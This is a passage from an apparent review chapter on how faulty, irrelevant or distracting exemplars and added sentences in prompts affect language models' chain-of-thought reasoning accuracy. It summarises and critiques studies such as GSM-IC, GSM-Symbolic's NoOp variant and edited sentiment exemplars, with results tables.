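When the exemplars were irrelevant to the query, 15 of the 20 model solutions that Wang and colleagues examined were irrelevant too. Many were about stock topics such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. When the exemplars' language was shuffled, 14 of 20 solutions had their sentences in an unworkable order. The model copied the exemplars' irrelevance and disorder, but when their logic was invalid, it used valid logic of its own.

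A likely reason is that irrelevance is an easy pattern to continue. Every exemplar in that prompt ignores the question and solves some other problem. The invalid solutions share no such rule. One subtracts where it should add, another invents a number of workers, and a third multiplies and then subtracts 1. A model imitating them would find little to copy beyond "use the numbers in the question and arrive at an answer", and valid reasoning from pretraining does that well.

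Relevance here means how well a rationale fits its *own* question. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, gave models GSM8K problems after exemplars from different tasks, such as judging statements about sport, in which each rationale addressed its question. The models still worked through the arithmetic. Some of these prompts did nearly as well as prompts with arithmetic exemplars and much better than simply asking the model to think step by step. A model apparently picks up how the rationale relates to its question, and the subject of the exemplars matters less.

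Flan-PaLM is the exception in the table. Its accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 63.8% and 65.8% however the researchers altered the rationales, but fell to 21.8% when they removed them. Its instruction tuning had included arithmetic and factual questions with written reasoning, and it seems to have needed the exemplars only as a signal to write out its steps. On Bamboogle, the damaged prompts lowered its score from 56.9 to between 49.3 and 54.0. Wang and colleagues do not consider these losses significant, and with 125 questions they may well be noise, but all seven damaged prompts did worse than the intact one.

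Wang and colleagues conclude that models gain most of their reasoning ability in pretraining, at least for these tasks, and that exemplars mainly show what the output should look like. They also point out that if a user wanted invalid solutions, perhaps to collect typical mistakes for a lesson, the model would fail the task even though the eight invalid exemplars describe it fairly. Reliance on prior knowledge protects a model from accidental errors in a prompt, but can also make it ignore deliberate ones.

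### Unusual symbols, harder tasks and a cipher

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) had already changed one element of the exemplars at a time and measured the effect, mainly on a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. It distinguished symbols (such as numbers, dates and names), patterns (such as equations) and the remaining text. In one arithmetic prompt, Greek letters replaced the numbers, so that a boy starts with α toys and receives β from each parent. PaLM then solved 25.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 27.4% with ordinary numbers and 10.1% without rationales, so the prompt with Greek letters kept 90% of the gain from rationales.

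The effect of changing the symbols in exemplars varied by task in Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's experiments, although they conclude that the exact symbols are mostly immaterial. On a task about dates, replacing every date with the word "DATE" kept only 43% of the gain. On a task of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, replacing the athletes and their activities with invented ones kept 38%. One of those exemplars presents juggling paper cups as part of basketball. The task depends on knowing who plays which sport, and the strange facts in the exemplars evidently did some harm.

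A different objection, from Wang and colleagues, is that Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh generally changed the question along with the rationale, so most of their altered rationales were still correct. For example, the arithmetic can be valid even in a problem about a boy who starts with 5.5 toys. Some of the altered exemplars did contain errors (in one, 31 April follows 30 April in the year 3069), but the experiments with replaced symbols mainly show that a model can learn from examples with unfamiliar contents, and show much less about false reasoning.

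Critics also argued that the early studies covered too few tasks and that those tasks were too easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded by testing OpenAI's Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. For each task, they wrote three exemplars with invalid reasoning but correct final answers. Averaged over the tasks, Codex did almost as well with invalid rationales as with valid ones, and better than with exemplars that gave only answers, though results varied widely from task to task.

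The description of the prompts' reasoning as completely illogical is too strong for at least one exemplar, which evaluates "not ((not not True))". Its rationale crosses out a "not" on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives, but only after correctly stating that brackets come first and that "not" takes priority over "and" and "or". A model could learn the useful part and disregard the rest. The result also depends on a single model and one hand-written set of errors.

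While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found mistakes in the supposedly valid exemplars that other researchers had published for three of the tasks. One solution changes −41 to −61 without explanation, then gives −61 × −3 as 123, the right answer to the original problem. Those researchers confirmed the errors. Earlier studies had therefore used some invalid reasoning by accident, and nobody had noticed it from the scores.

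*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, where every decoding step has one correct result. Each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "fgnl" decodes to "stay" if the shift is 13. GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts without worked steps, but averaged 32% when given one exemplar showing a word decoded letter by letter.

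The researchers then introduced errors into the exemplar in two ways. In one version, they replaced the decoded letters with random ones, so that w, a, b and i supposedly spelled "stay". In the other, the instructions described a shift of 13 but the exemplar used a shift of 14. GPT-4 did about as well with either version as with the correct exemplar.

However, the faulty exemplar had little chance of misleading GPT-4 in this prompt. The instructions stated the rule in words, and GPT-4 was unusually accurate at a shift of 13 in general. That shift is by far the most common one in web text, because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

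The steps that GPT-4 wrote itself made a much larger difference. When the prompt told it to put an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without worked steps. Telling it to keep thinking about the hidden letters did not help. Jason Wei and colleagues had tested a similar idea with their rows of dots. This fits the results for invalid rationales. An exemplar helps if it gets the model to write down useful intermediate results, which can happen even when the exemplar's own results are wrong.

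### Marking a wrong solution as wrong

In all of these prompts, bad reasoning takes the place of a good solution. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, instead gave each exemplar a correct explanation followed by one marked as wrong. In one exemplar, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The correct explanation is 3 × 2 = 6, then 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 52 = 624. The wrong one uses the same equations in a different order, so that James writes 624 pages a week to each friend and 12 pages a year.

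A program produced the wrong explanations by shuffling the positions of the numbers, equations and names in a correct solution, which is the flaw that Wang and colleagues call incoherent objects. With four exemplars, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. It also improved on the five other datasets tested, by about 4 to 14 points.

The type of error in the wrong explanation made only a small difference. In a preliminary test on GSM8K, accuracy ranged from 76.0% with invalid reasoning to 80.2% with irrelevant language. The story about Patricia's hair was harmful as a model solution but harmless or even useful as an example of what not to do.

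Chia and colleagues explain the gains by comparison with people, who learn from mistakes as well as from good examples. This explanation is less certain for two reasons. On three of the seven datasets, ordinary rationales did slightly worse than none (67.2% against 69.3% on one arithmetic set), so part of the improvement there makes up for a loss. The main comparison also includes neither a prompt with the same wrong explanations not marked as wrong, nor one with a second correct explanation instead, so the benefit could come partly from longer prompts with more worked steps.

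Even so, the experiment shows that false reasoning in a prompt does not always mislead a model. Without the word "wrong", the reasoning suggests that the writer wants more solutions of the same kind. Adding the word marks the same text as something to avoid, and GPT-3.5-Turbo treated it that way.

### Forty false exemplars

The prompts with unmarked errors were all short. Wang and colleagues used at most eight exemplars, Schaeffer and colleagues three, and Prabhakar and colleagues one. Yang and colleagues increased the number to 40 and found much more damage. They tested open LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and made either the final answer or the rationale wrong while keeping the other correct.

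| Task | False answer after a correct rationale | False rationale before a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips: is the coin still heads up? | "Yes" and "no" swapped | "Flipped" becomes "not flipped", and "is" becomes "not is" |
| Date problems | A random date | Dates moved by 30 days |
| GSM8K | A random number | Plus swapped with minus, and multiplication with division |

With four or five exemplars, neither kind of error had much effect, in line with the earlier studies. (This also suggests that wrong final answers were not the main reason irrelevant exemplars did so badly in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Those exemplars also had wrong answers, ending with 21 chocolates instead of 39.) As the number of exemplars grew, the prompts with errors fell further behind. At 40 exemplars, accuracy on GSM8K and date problems had dropped by about half, whether the errors were in the answers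 or the rationales.

On coin flips, false rationales did little harm at any length. False answers caused the steepest decline of all, because the models began to reverse their answers systematically. Even an 8-billion-parameter model did this, which Yang and colleagues count as evidence against Jerry Wei and colleagues' finding that small models do not learn to follow flipped labels.

The two tasks may differ too much for their results to contradict each other directly. To follow flipped sentiment labels, a model has to judge the review and produce the opposite of the usual label in one step. In the coin-flip prompts, the rationale first works out correctly which side is up, and the answer then contradicts it. The model only has to learn to answer with the opposite of what the reasoning concludes. This rule is simple, and the exemplars show both the conclusion and its reversal, so a small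 model may be able to learn it even though it could not learn to reverse a judgement it never wrote down.

No such rule exists for the random answers on GSM8K and the date problems. All a model can learn from 40 random answers is that the final answer is unrelated to the reasoning before it. A model that learned this would do worse without making any particular error, which fits the more gradual decline on these tasks. Kossen and colleagues suggest that capable models might imitate the randomness of random labels, and this would apply here too.

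The swapped-operator experiment differs from Wang and colleagues' in both the number of exemplars and the kind of error. Their invalid solutions went wrong in eight different ways but contained only true equations. The swapped operators follow one rule throughout the prompt and make the equations false, for example by changing 32 + 42 = 74 to 32 − 42 = 74. A model could learn such a systematic error, while 40 solutions with unrelated errors might do less harm. Neither study compares the two kinds of error at the same prompt length.

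The source of the exemplars also changed with their number, which complicates the comparison further. Jason Wei and colleagues had published only a handful for each task, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 40 more from the training data and then added the errors. The longest prompts must therefore have consisted mostly or entirely of GPT-4's solutions, while the shortest could have used the hand-written ones. Comparing correct and false exemplars at the same prompt length rules out the possibility that GPT-4's solutions are just poorer examples, but not that they do more harm once errors are added. If GPT-4's solutions contain more equations than the hand-written ones, for instance, swapping the operators adds more errors to each solution.

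A better design would take all exemplars from one source, as *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does in its tests of spoiled exemplars. GPT-4o drafts the exemplars for every prompt length from 1 to 12, people check them, and every model receives the same lists. The errors, such as a deleted or repeated step or a slightly altered number, are milder than those Yang and colleagues used.

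Yang and colleagues also recorded the probability of each token as a model wrote its solution. In their example, the probabilities were steady after correct exemplars and fluctuated after false ones. They suggest that the model detected the errors and lost confidence. A simpler explanation is that text with false equations is hard to predict, so after a lot of it in the prompt, the model spreads its probability over more tokens. The effect resembles what Kossen and colleagues measured with random labels, where certainty fell before accuracy did.

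### Errors that prior knowledge cannot repair

In most of these tests, models could solve the problems despite false exemplars because they had already learned how in pretraining. Wang and colleagues therefore called for tests on tasks where pretraining helps less. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) introduces *NoRa*, a dataset of noisy rationales that includes such tasks.

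The dataset has two kinds of noise. *Irrelevant thoughts* are true but unhelpful, such as a remark about how many genes siblings share in a problem about who is whose aunt. (The next section covers irrelevant statements in the *problem* itself.) *Inaccurate thoughts* are relevant but false. In both cases, the question and final answer stay correct, and the noise sits between correct steps, so a reader could still recover the intended method. These noisy solutions resemble a real prompt writer's mistakes more than a solution with no valid steps does.

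One of the inaccurate thoughts is "5+5=10" in a base-9 problem, where the correct result is 11 (one nine and one unit). This error agrees with the model's pretrained prior, while the correct steps contradict it. A model that relies on its prior would correct a false step in ordinary arithmetic, as text-davinci-002 apparently did, but would make the mistake in base 9. The accuracy of the exemplars should matter more in such a task, for the same reason that correct labels matter more when a model cannot guess the rule.

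### Exemplars and newer models

False exemplars can only mislead a model that uses exemplars. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that worked exemplars no longer improve the reasoning of recent strong models compared with a plain request to think step by step. The exemplars mainly help put the output in the expected format. More elaborate exemplars did not help these models either, apparently because the models tend to ignore the reasoning in them. Weaker models may still benefit from exemplars.

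Flan-PaLM had behaved much the same way in 2022. If a model ignores the content of its exemplars, its resistance to invalid reasoning is no sign that it recognised the errors or worked out what the writer meant, because good solutions would have just as little effect on it. Content may still matter in long prompts, since the damage in Yang and colleagues' experiment appeared only there. Their models were also weaker than the leading ones of the time, so it is hard to say whether 40 false solutions would affect a stronger model.

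Exemplars can still change how much a model writes. Yang and colleagues gave ordinary models long solutions as exemplars, taken from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights then solved up to 63.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 59.0% after short hand-written exemplars. Its average output grew from 415 to 1,305 tokens. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned LLaMA model with 8 billion weights improved from 77.0% to 82.5% with one set of long exemplars but fell to 62.0% with another, longer set.

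These gains are measured against short exemplars, not against a prompt without exemplars. Short solutions may hurt a capable model's performance by leading it to write only a few lines. If so, long solutions would partly undo a problem that the exemplars had caused. This would be consistent with the finding that strong models do well without exemplars.

Format and reasoning are easier to separate when the prompt states the format in words. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) does this with questions about clock time, where one minute after 1:59 is 3:00 if the clocks go forward. The exemplars contain questions and answers but no rationales. The table shows the percentage of 500 questions answered exactly right.

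| Model | Question only | Rules and format stated | Same, with 2 exemplars | Same, with 8 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 41.0 | 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 41.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 28.0 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 67.8 |

The fair baseline for the exemplars is the second column of scores, because the prompts with exemplars also state the rules. Exemplars added almost nothing for Phi-4 beyond what the written instructions had already achieved. For Gemma, they added 11 points, although all of its answers were in a permitted format before it saw any exemplars, so they taught it something other than how to use a permitted format. They may have taught it only which of the five permitted kinds of answer to give, since they always matched the type of question.

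The apparent decline in GPT-5-nano's and Gemini's accuracy between two and eight exemplars is probably an artefact of the scoring. The researchers had answers from these models to 478 of the 500 questions with two exemplars but only 412 with eight, and they counted every missing answer as wrong. GPT-5-nano got about 80% of the answered questions right with two exemplars and 82% with eight. Two exemplars gave it a small gain that was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that exemplars helped or hurt this model.

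## Irrelevant facts and unrepresentative exemplars

Every statement in a prompt can be true and every solution correct, and the model may still go wrong because of something that doesn't matter to the query. A distractor in the query gives the model a fact that it has to leave out. Distractors in the exemplars create a different problem, since the query may be perfectly ordinary and the exemplars a poor guide to it. Researchers need separate experiments for these two cases, because the same exemplars can help in one and do harm in the other. (The previous section covered irrelevant text in the rationale.)

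### One extra sentence in the problem

Lucy has 65 dollars in the bank, pays in 15 and withdraws 4, which leaves 76. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added that the monthly rent of Lucy's mother is 10 dollars. With each of three ways of prompting, the model subtracted the rent as well and answered 66. (This is a different Shi from the one whose mathematical theory of model size an earlier section described.)

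The problem belongs to GSM-IC, a dataset that the researchers derived from 100 base problems in GSM8K. The base problems take two to seven steps, and at least one of the tested prompting methods could solve each of them. Just before the question, the researchers inserted one sentence that leaves the answer unchanged. They varied it in three ways:

- The sentence could be close to the problem's topic or far from it, like a remark about someone's shoe size.
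- The person in it could be connected with a character in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or not ("Ada").
- Its number could be within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or solution, or outside that range.

Eight sentence templates, ten names and eight numbers allow up to 640 variants of each problem, and the full dataset has 58,052. The researchers checked the inserted sentences by hand and repaired questions that had become ambiguous. In one problem, Kim's mother plants potatoes just before the question "How many cherry saplings does she have left?", so they replaced "she" with "Kim". For the experiments, they randomly sampled 4,000 variants covering all 100 base problems.

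Most of the tests used code-davinci-002, the largest Codex model from the experiments with reversed labels. Each few-shot prompt had one exemplar, a problem about how many apples Elsa and Anna have together. In chain-of-thought prompting, the exemplar's solution works through the steps. In least-to-most prompting, the solution splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. In program prompting, the solution is a few lines of Python, which the researchers run to get the answer.

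They scored each method in two ways:

micro accuracy = variants solved / all variants

macro accuracy = base problems with every variant solved / all base problems

The table gives micro accuracy in percent, with macro accuracy in brackets. The first column of scores is for the base problems without a distractor.

| Method | Base problems | Distractor in query | Distractor in query and exemplar | Distractor in query, plus instruction to ignore such facts |
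|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 (6) | 76.8 (14) | 77.8 (15) |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 (18) | 80.7 (28) | 80.6 (25) |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 (5) | 62.2 (9) | 56.7 (6) |

Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered the three methods' accuracy by 16 to 29 points. Part of this drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 95% of the base problems but only 60.3% of the set they came from, so it probably solved some of the base problems by luck and could fail them after any change of wording. But this can't explain why some distractors lowered accuracy more than others. Chain-of-thought accuracy was 80.7% with off-topic sentences and 63.1% with on-topic ones. Distractors that included a name connected with a character in the problem also made the task harder, while the size of the number in the distractor mattered less.

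The macro scores are low partly because the measure is strict. The sample has about 40 variants per problem, and a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each one would get all 40 right only 13% of the time. The models evidently could solve most of the problems. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 solutions for each variant, with either chain-of-thought or least-to-most prompting, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the variants. Taking the most common answer among the 20 raised chain-of-thought accuracy to 88.1% and least-to-most accuracy to 93.4%.

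### Exemplars with a distractor to ignore

In the fourth column of the table, the exemplar also contains a distractor. Its problem includes the fact that Liz has 4 peaches, along with the facts about Elsa's and Anna's apples. The solution is the same as before, with no reference to the peaches.

This small change recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy with chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, and about a quarter with programs. The solution doesn't explain why the peaches are irrelevant, so the model must have picked up something from their absence there. An instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" worked about as well with the first two methods, and combining it with the peach exemplar helped only a little more. Perhaps the exemplar and the instruction both convey that a number in the problem need not appear in the solution.

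The exemplar with the peaches didn't clearly lower accuracy on ordinary problems either. On the GSM8K development set, chain-of-thought accuracy was 59.3% with the peaches and 60.3% without them, while least-to-most accuracy was 61.9% with them and 59.8% without. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, all three methods did slightly better with the peaches.

More exemplars did not have the same benefit. Shi and colleagues compared their single exemplar with a chain-of-thought prompt containing four exemplars without irrelevant facts, some of which needed more steps. The longer prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3% to 66.3%. On problems that contained irrelevant facts and needed more than two steps, it lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 69.4%, or from 76.0% to 70.6% when the prompts included the instruction to ignore irrelevant facts. Shi and colleagues attribute these drops to overfitting.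 Four exemplars in which every number is needed may make a model more likely to use every number in the next problem, but the prompts also differ in the difficulty of their exemplars, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

The evidence that distractor exemplars help comes from one model and one added sentence. The researchers also tested text-davinci-003, whose accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 80.0% to 68.4% when the query had a distractor, but they did not report whether adding the sentence about peaches to the exemplar helped this model.

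### The NoOp test on later models

A later test was less encouraging. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by filling in new names and numbers. For a variant called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seems relevant but requires no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

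The researchers normally used eight ordinary GSM8K exemplars with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the versions without and with the clause.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B (instruction-tuned) | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
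| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues then changed the exemplars in two ways. In one test, all eight came from other NoOp problems, each with a useless clause and a solution that ignored it. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In the other test, all eight were versions of the same problem as the query, with different numbers and no useless clause. Although these exemplars demonstrated exactly the steps needed, the main models' scores stayed within the normal variation. Some models that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a great deal with these exemplars, which the researchers call notable but don't explain.

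The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether an exemplar can teach a model to ignore a distractor. The studies used different models and different kinds of distractors. Liz's peaches involve another person and another fruit, while the small kiwis are among the kiwis to be counted. Some NoOp clauses also sound like instructions. One problem asks how much more ten sourdough loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. A reader could reasonably take the "if" to mean that the donation should be included in the calculation. Eight exemplars with clauses to ignore should have corrected that impression, but they didn't for the two models in that test.

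Critics have questioned the statistics behind other parts of *GSM-Symbolic*. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 open models on its main set, which changes only names and numbers. Only eight showed a statistically significant change from the original GSM8K problems, and half of those eight changes were explained by the larger numbers in the new versions. These objections don't easily apply to the NoOp result, which Długosz and colleagues didn't study. The problems in both columns of the table come from the same templates, so larger numbers affect both, and the losses range from 15 to 63 points.

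Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the NoOp problems, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, wrote their own version and gave it to Llama-3.3-70B without exemplars. As a control, they used neutral descriptions with the same length and numbers as the NoOp clauses. These were less distracting, so the extra length and numbers can't account for the whole loss. Based on measurements inside the model, Qu and Gomes place the failure at the stage where the model determines which operations the problem needs, before it inserts the numbers. This matches the kiwi error, an unnecessary subtraction followed by correct arithmetic.

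Other tests vary the number of distractors. *GSM-DC*, a benchmark introduced in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), represents each problem as a network of quantities, so researchers can add irrelevant ones without changing the solution. Errors rose roughly as a power of the number of distractors, and rose faster for problems that needed more steps. The models chose more wrong steps and made more arithmetic mistakes. Further training on problems with difficult distractors gave the best protection, which suggests that models can learn to ignore irrelevant facts, at least when trained on far more examples than fit in a prompt.

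### Correct exemplars that lower accuracy

The tests so far used queries with a distractor to see whether exemplars would help. Qiu and colleagues kept the query ordinary and altered the exemplars, using the edited film reviews from an earlier section, whose labels match their reversed sentiment. A typical one reads "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and has the correct label "negative".

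Each prompt contained 32 exemplars. Every exemplar and query came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis and answer only "positive" or "negative". The researchers replaced between none and all of the exemplars with edited ones and averaged the results over 100 random selections. As a control, they replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table shows accuracy in percent on ordinary reviews for some of the 15 models.

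| Model | No exemplars | Ordinary exemplars | Half edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
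| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

The paper's text describes the two largest losses as falls from 96.4% to 56.9% and from 98.2% to 66.0%, and presents the higher figures as scores with unedited exemplars. According to its full results, those are the scores without any exemplars. With unedited exemplars, Llama-2-7B scored 100.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.9%, so the edits lowered their scores by 43 and 33 points. Both models also scored far lower with the edited exemplars than with none.

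Small differences in this table mean little. The zero-shot scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 110, which suggests that the test set had only 110 queries and that one answer changes a score by almost a percentage point. The queries are also very easy for most of these models, so ordinary exemplars had little room to help, and the share of their gain that is kept would be a useless measure here.

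A neutral fact, such as a sentence about the sunrise, has no correct sentiment label, so these exemplars broke the link between review and label in a way the edited reviews did not. Yet they hurt the two models with the largest losses less than the edited reviews did. Llama-2-7B still dropped 14 points with only neutral facts as exemplars. Both prompts stated the task and used the same two labels, so any explanation of the larger losses has to involve the content of the edited reviews.

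Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the reversal of sentiment as part of the rule. If all 32 exemplars pair words like "wonderful" with "negative", a model that overlooks "can't" is in much the same position as one given flipped labels, and could learn to label praise "negative". However, Llama-2-7B's score of 56.9% is close to chance and far from what a model that had fully adopted the reversed rule would score.

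Another control varied how closely the edited reviews resembled the originals. When the researchers paired the plain "this film is wonderful" with a long-winded negation, a small share of edited exemplars did less harm than in the main test. The most damaging edits kept almost all of the original wording.

### Where the edited exemplars stand

The position of the edited exemplars also mattered. Qiu and colleagues put them at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt, or scattered them at random. With 28 of the 32 exemplars edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last and 72.9% when they were scattered. They conclude that the exemplars nearest the query strongly affect small models, which would agree with the recency bias described earlier.

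But the other small models don't follow this pattern. With 24 edited exemplars, Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first (83.4%) and best when they came last (97.1%). Qwen2.5-3B also did worst when they came first (89.8%). Even Llama-2-7B scored lowest with 24 edited exemplars when they were in the middle. The comparison is also noisy, since Llama-2-7B scored 88.2% here with 24 exemplars edited at random but 80.3% under the same condition in the main experiment. These results suggest that position matters for smaller models and that the worst position depends on the model. Most larger models varied by only about a point.

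### Distractors in correct solutions

The logic test used a stricter edit that left the question, rationale and answer unchanged. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the exemplars and shuffled the premises. If an exemplar stated that Alice is a famous musician, the edited version might add that Bob is one too. Each prompt had eight exemplars, and the model had to judge whether a statement was true, false or uncertain. The table gives percent accuracy on the hardest problems, averaged over five runs.

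| Model | No exemplars | Ordinary exemplars | All with distractors | Points lost | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 | 5.9 | −23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 5.3 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 | 6.9 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 3.7 | 77% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 0.5 | 90% |

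The paper's percentages for these losses are relative changes, not percentage points. Its "10.2%" for Llama-3.1-8B is a drop of 5.9 points from 57.8.

On the easiest logic problems, no model lost more than about a point. The losses on harder problems are real but modest, and they can't be attributed to the distractors alone, because the order of the premises also changed. Llama-3.1-8B did no better with the altered exemplars than with none, although it had little to gain from exemplars to begin with.

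The mathematics test, run only on Llama-2 models, added irrelevant numbers to 16 exemplars. A problem about 4 marbles and 7 more might also give their weight in kilograms, although the question was still how many marbles there were. When every exemplar had such numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the complex problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the scores of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models did not fall.

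This seems to contradict the peaches result, where the irrelevant sentence didn't hurt accuracy on ordinary problems. The amount of irrelevant material could explain the difference. The peaches prompt added one sentence to a single exemplar, while this one put irrelevant numbers in all 16. With only four of the 16 altered, Llama-2-7B lost 3.7 points on the complex problems and less than one on the simple ones. The model may matter too, since the larger Llama-2 models didn't lose accuracy on the complex problems.

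### Correct and useful are different properties

An exemplar is correct if its label or answer is the right one for its own input. No other part of the prompt can change that. Qiu and colleagues define its usefulness by comparing two prompts:

usefulness of exemplar *i* = error rate without exemplar *i* − error rate with exemplar *i*

If the model makes errors on 12% of queries without an exemplar and 10% with it, the exemplar's usefulness is +2 points; if the rates are reversed, it is −2 points. Usefulness depends on the model, the other exemplars and the queries, so a correct exemplar can be useful for one set of queries and harmful for another.

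To describe how edited exemplars affect a prompt, the researchers assign each exemplar a weight *w*ᵢ, its influence on the answer, so that the weights add up to 1. The influence of the edited ones is

*m* = Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over the edited exemplars

With equal weights, *m* is simply the share of exemplars that are edited. Suppose instead that half of 32 exemplars are edited and that the model gives the last 16 twice as much weight as the first 16. If the edited ones come last, *m* is 32/48, or two thirds. If they come first, it is one third. Removing an edited exemplar changes *m* to

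(*m* − *w*ᵢ) / (1 − *w*ᵢ)

which is smaller than *m* whenever some ordinary exemplars remain. If the error rate on ordinary queries rises with *m*, every edited exemplar therefore has negative usefulness for those queries, although it is correct. On edited queries the error rate may fall as *m* rises, and the same exemplar then has positive usefulness.

This account describes the results conveniently but does not predict them. The weights are not measured, so if a model does worse when the edited exemplars come first, the account can assign larger weights to those positions afterward. Qiu and colleagues call their account an abstraction, not a full description of what happens inside a model.

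Someone who checks a prompt by verifying each label would pass all 32 edited reviews. To find out that the reviews do harm, they would have to test the prompt on the kind of queries it is meant for and compare the results with those from a prompt without exemplars.

### How far resemblance explains the results

One possible lesson from both lines of research is that exemplars help when they resemble the query. The peaches resemble the distractors in GSM-IC, while negated reviews differ from ordinary queries. Qiu and colleagues tested this idea by also giving the models edited reviews as queries. The table shows accuracy in percent on those edited queries.

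| Model | No exemplars | Ordinary exemplars | Edited exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 79.1 | 45.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

Eleven of the 15 models did better on edited queries when given edited exemplars rather than ordinary ones. This is good evidence for the lesson and rules out the idea that the models couldn't make sense of the edited reviews. But six models, including five of those in the table, did better with no exemplars than with exemplars that matched the query.

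The two smallest models got worse. After the edited exemplars, Qwen3.5-2B scored 92.1% on ordinary reviews and 15.8% on edited ones. A model that judged reviews by words like "wonderful" and overlooked the negation would produce about this pattern. It is odd that exemplars contradicting such a habit would strengthen it, and the researchers do not explain why.

In the GSM-IC exemplar, the irrelevant sentence about Liz's peaches is close in topic to the apple problem. If the exemplar worked through close resemblance, it should have helped most with on-topic distractors. With chain-of-thought prompting it did, adding 7.1 points for on-topic sentences and 2.0 for off-topic ones. With least-to-most prompting, however, it added 2.2 points for on-topic sentences and 4.1 for off-topic ones. The model seems to have learned something more general than how to handle one kind of sentence.

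The NoOp results fit the lesson least. Exemplars with useless clauses shared the feature of the query that mattered, but they didn't help. Eight versions of the same problem without the useless clause mostly didn't help either.

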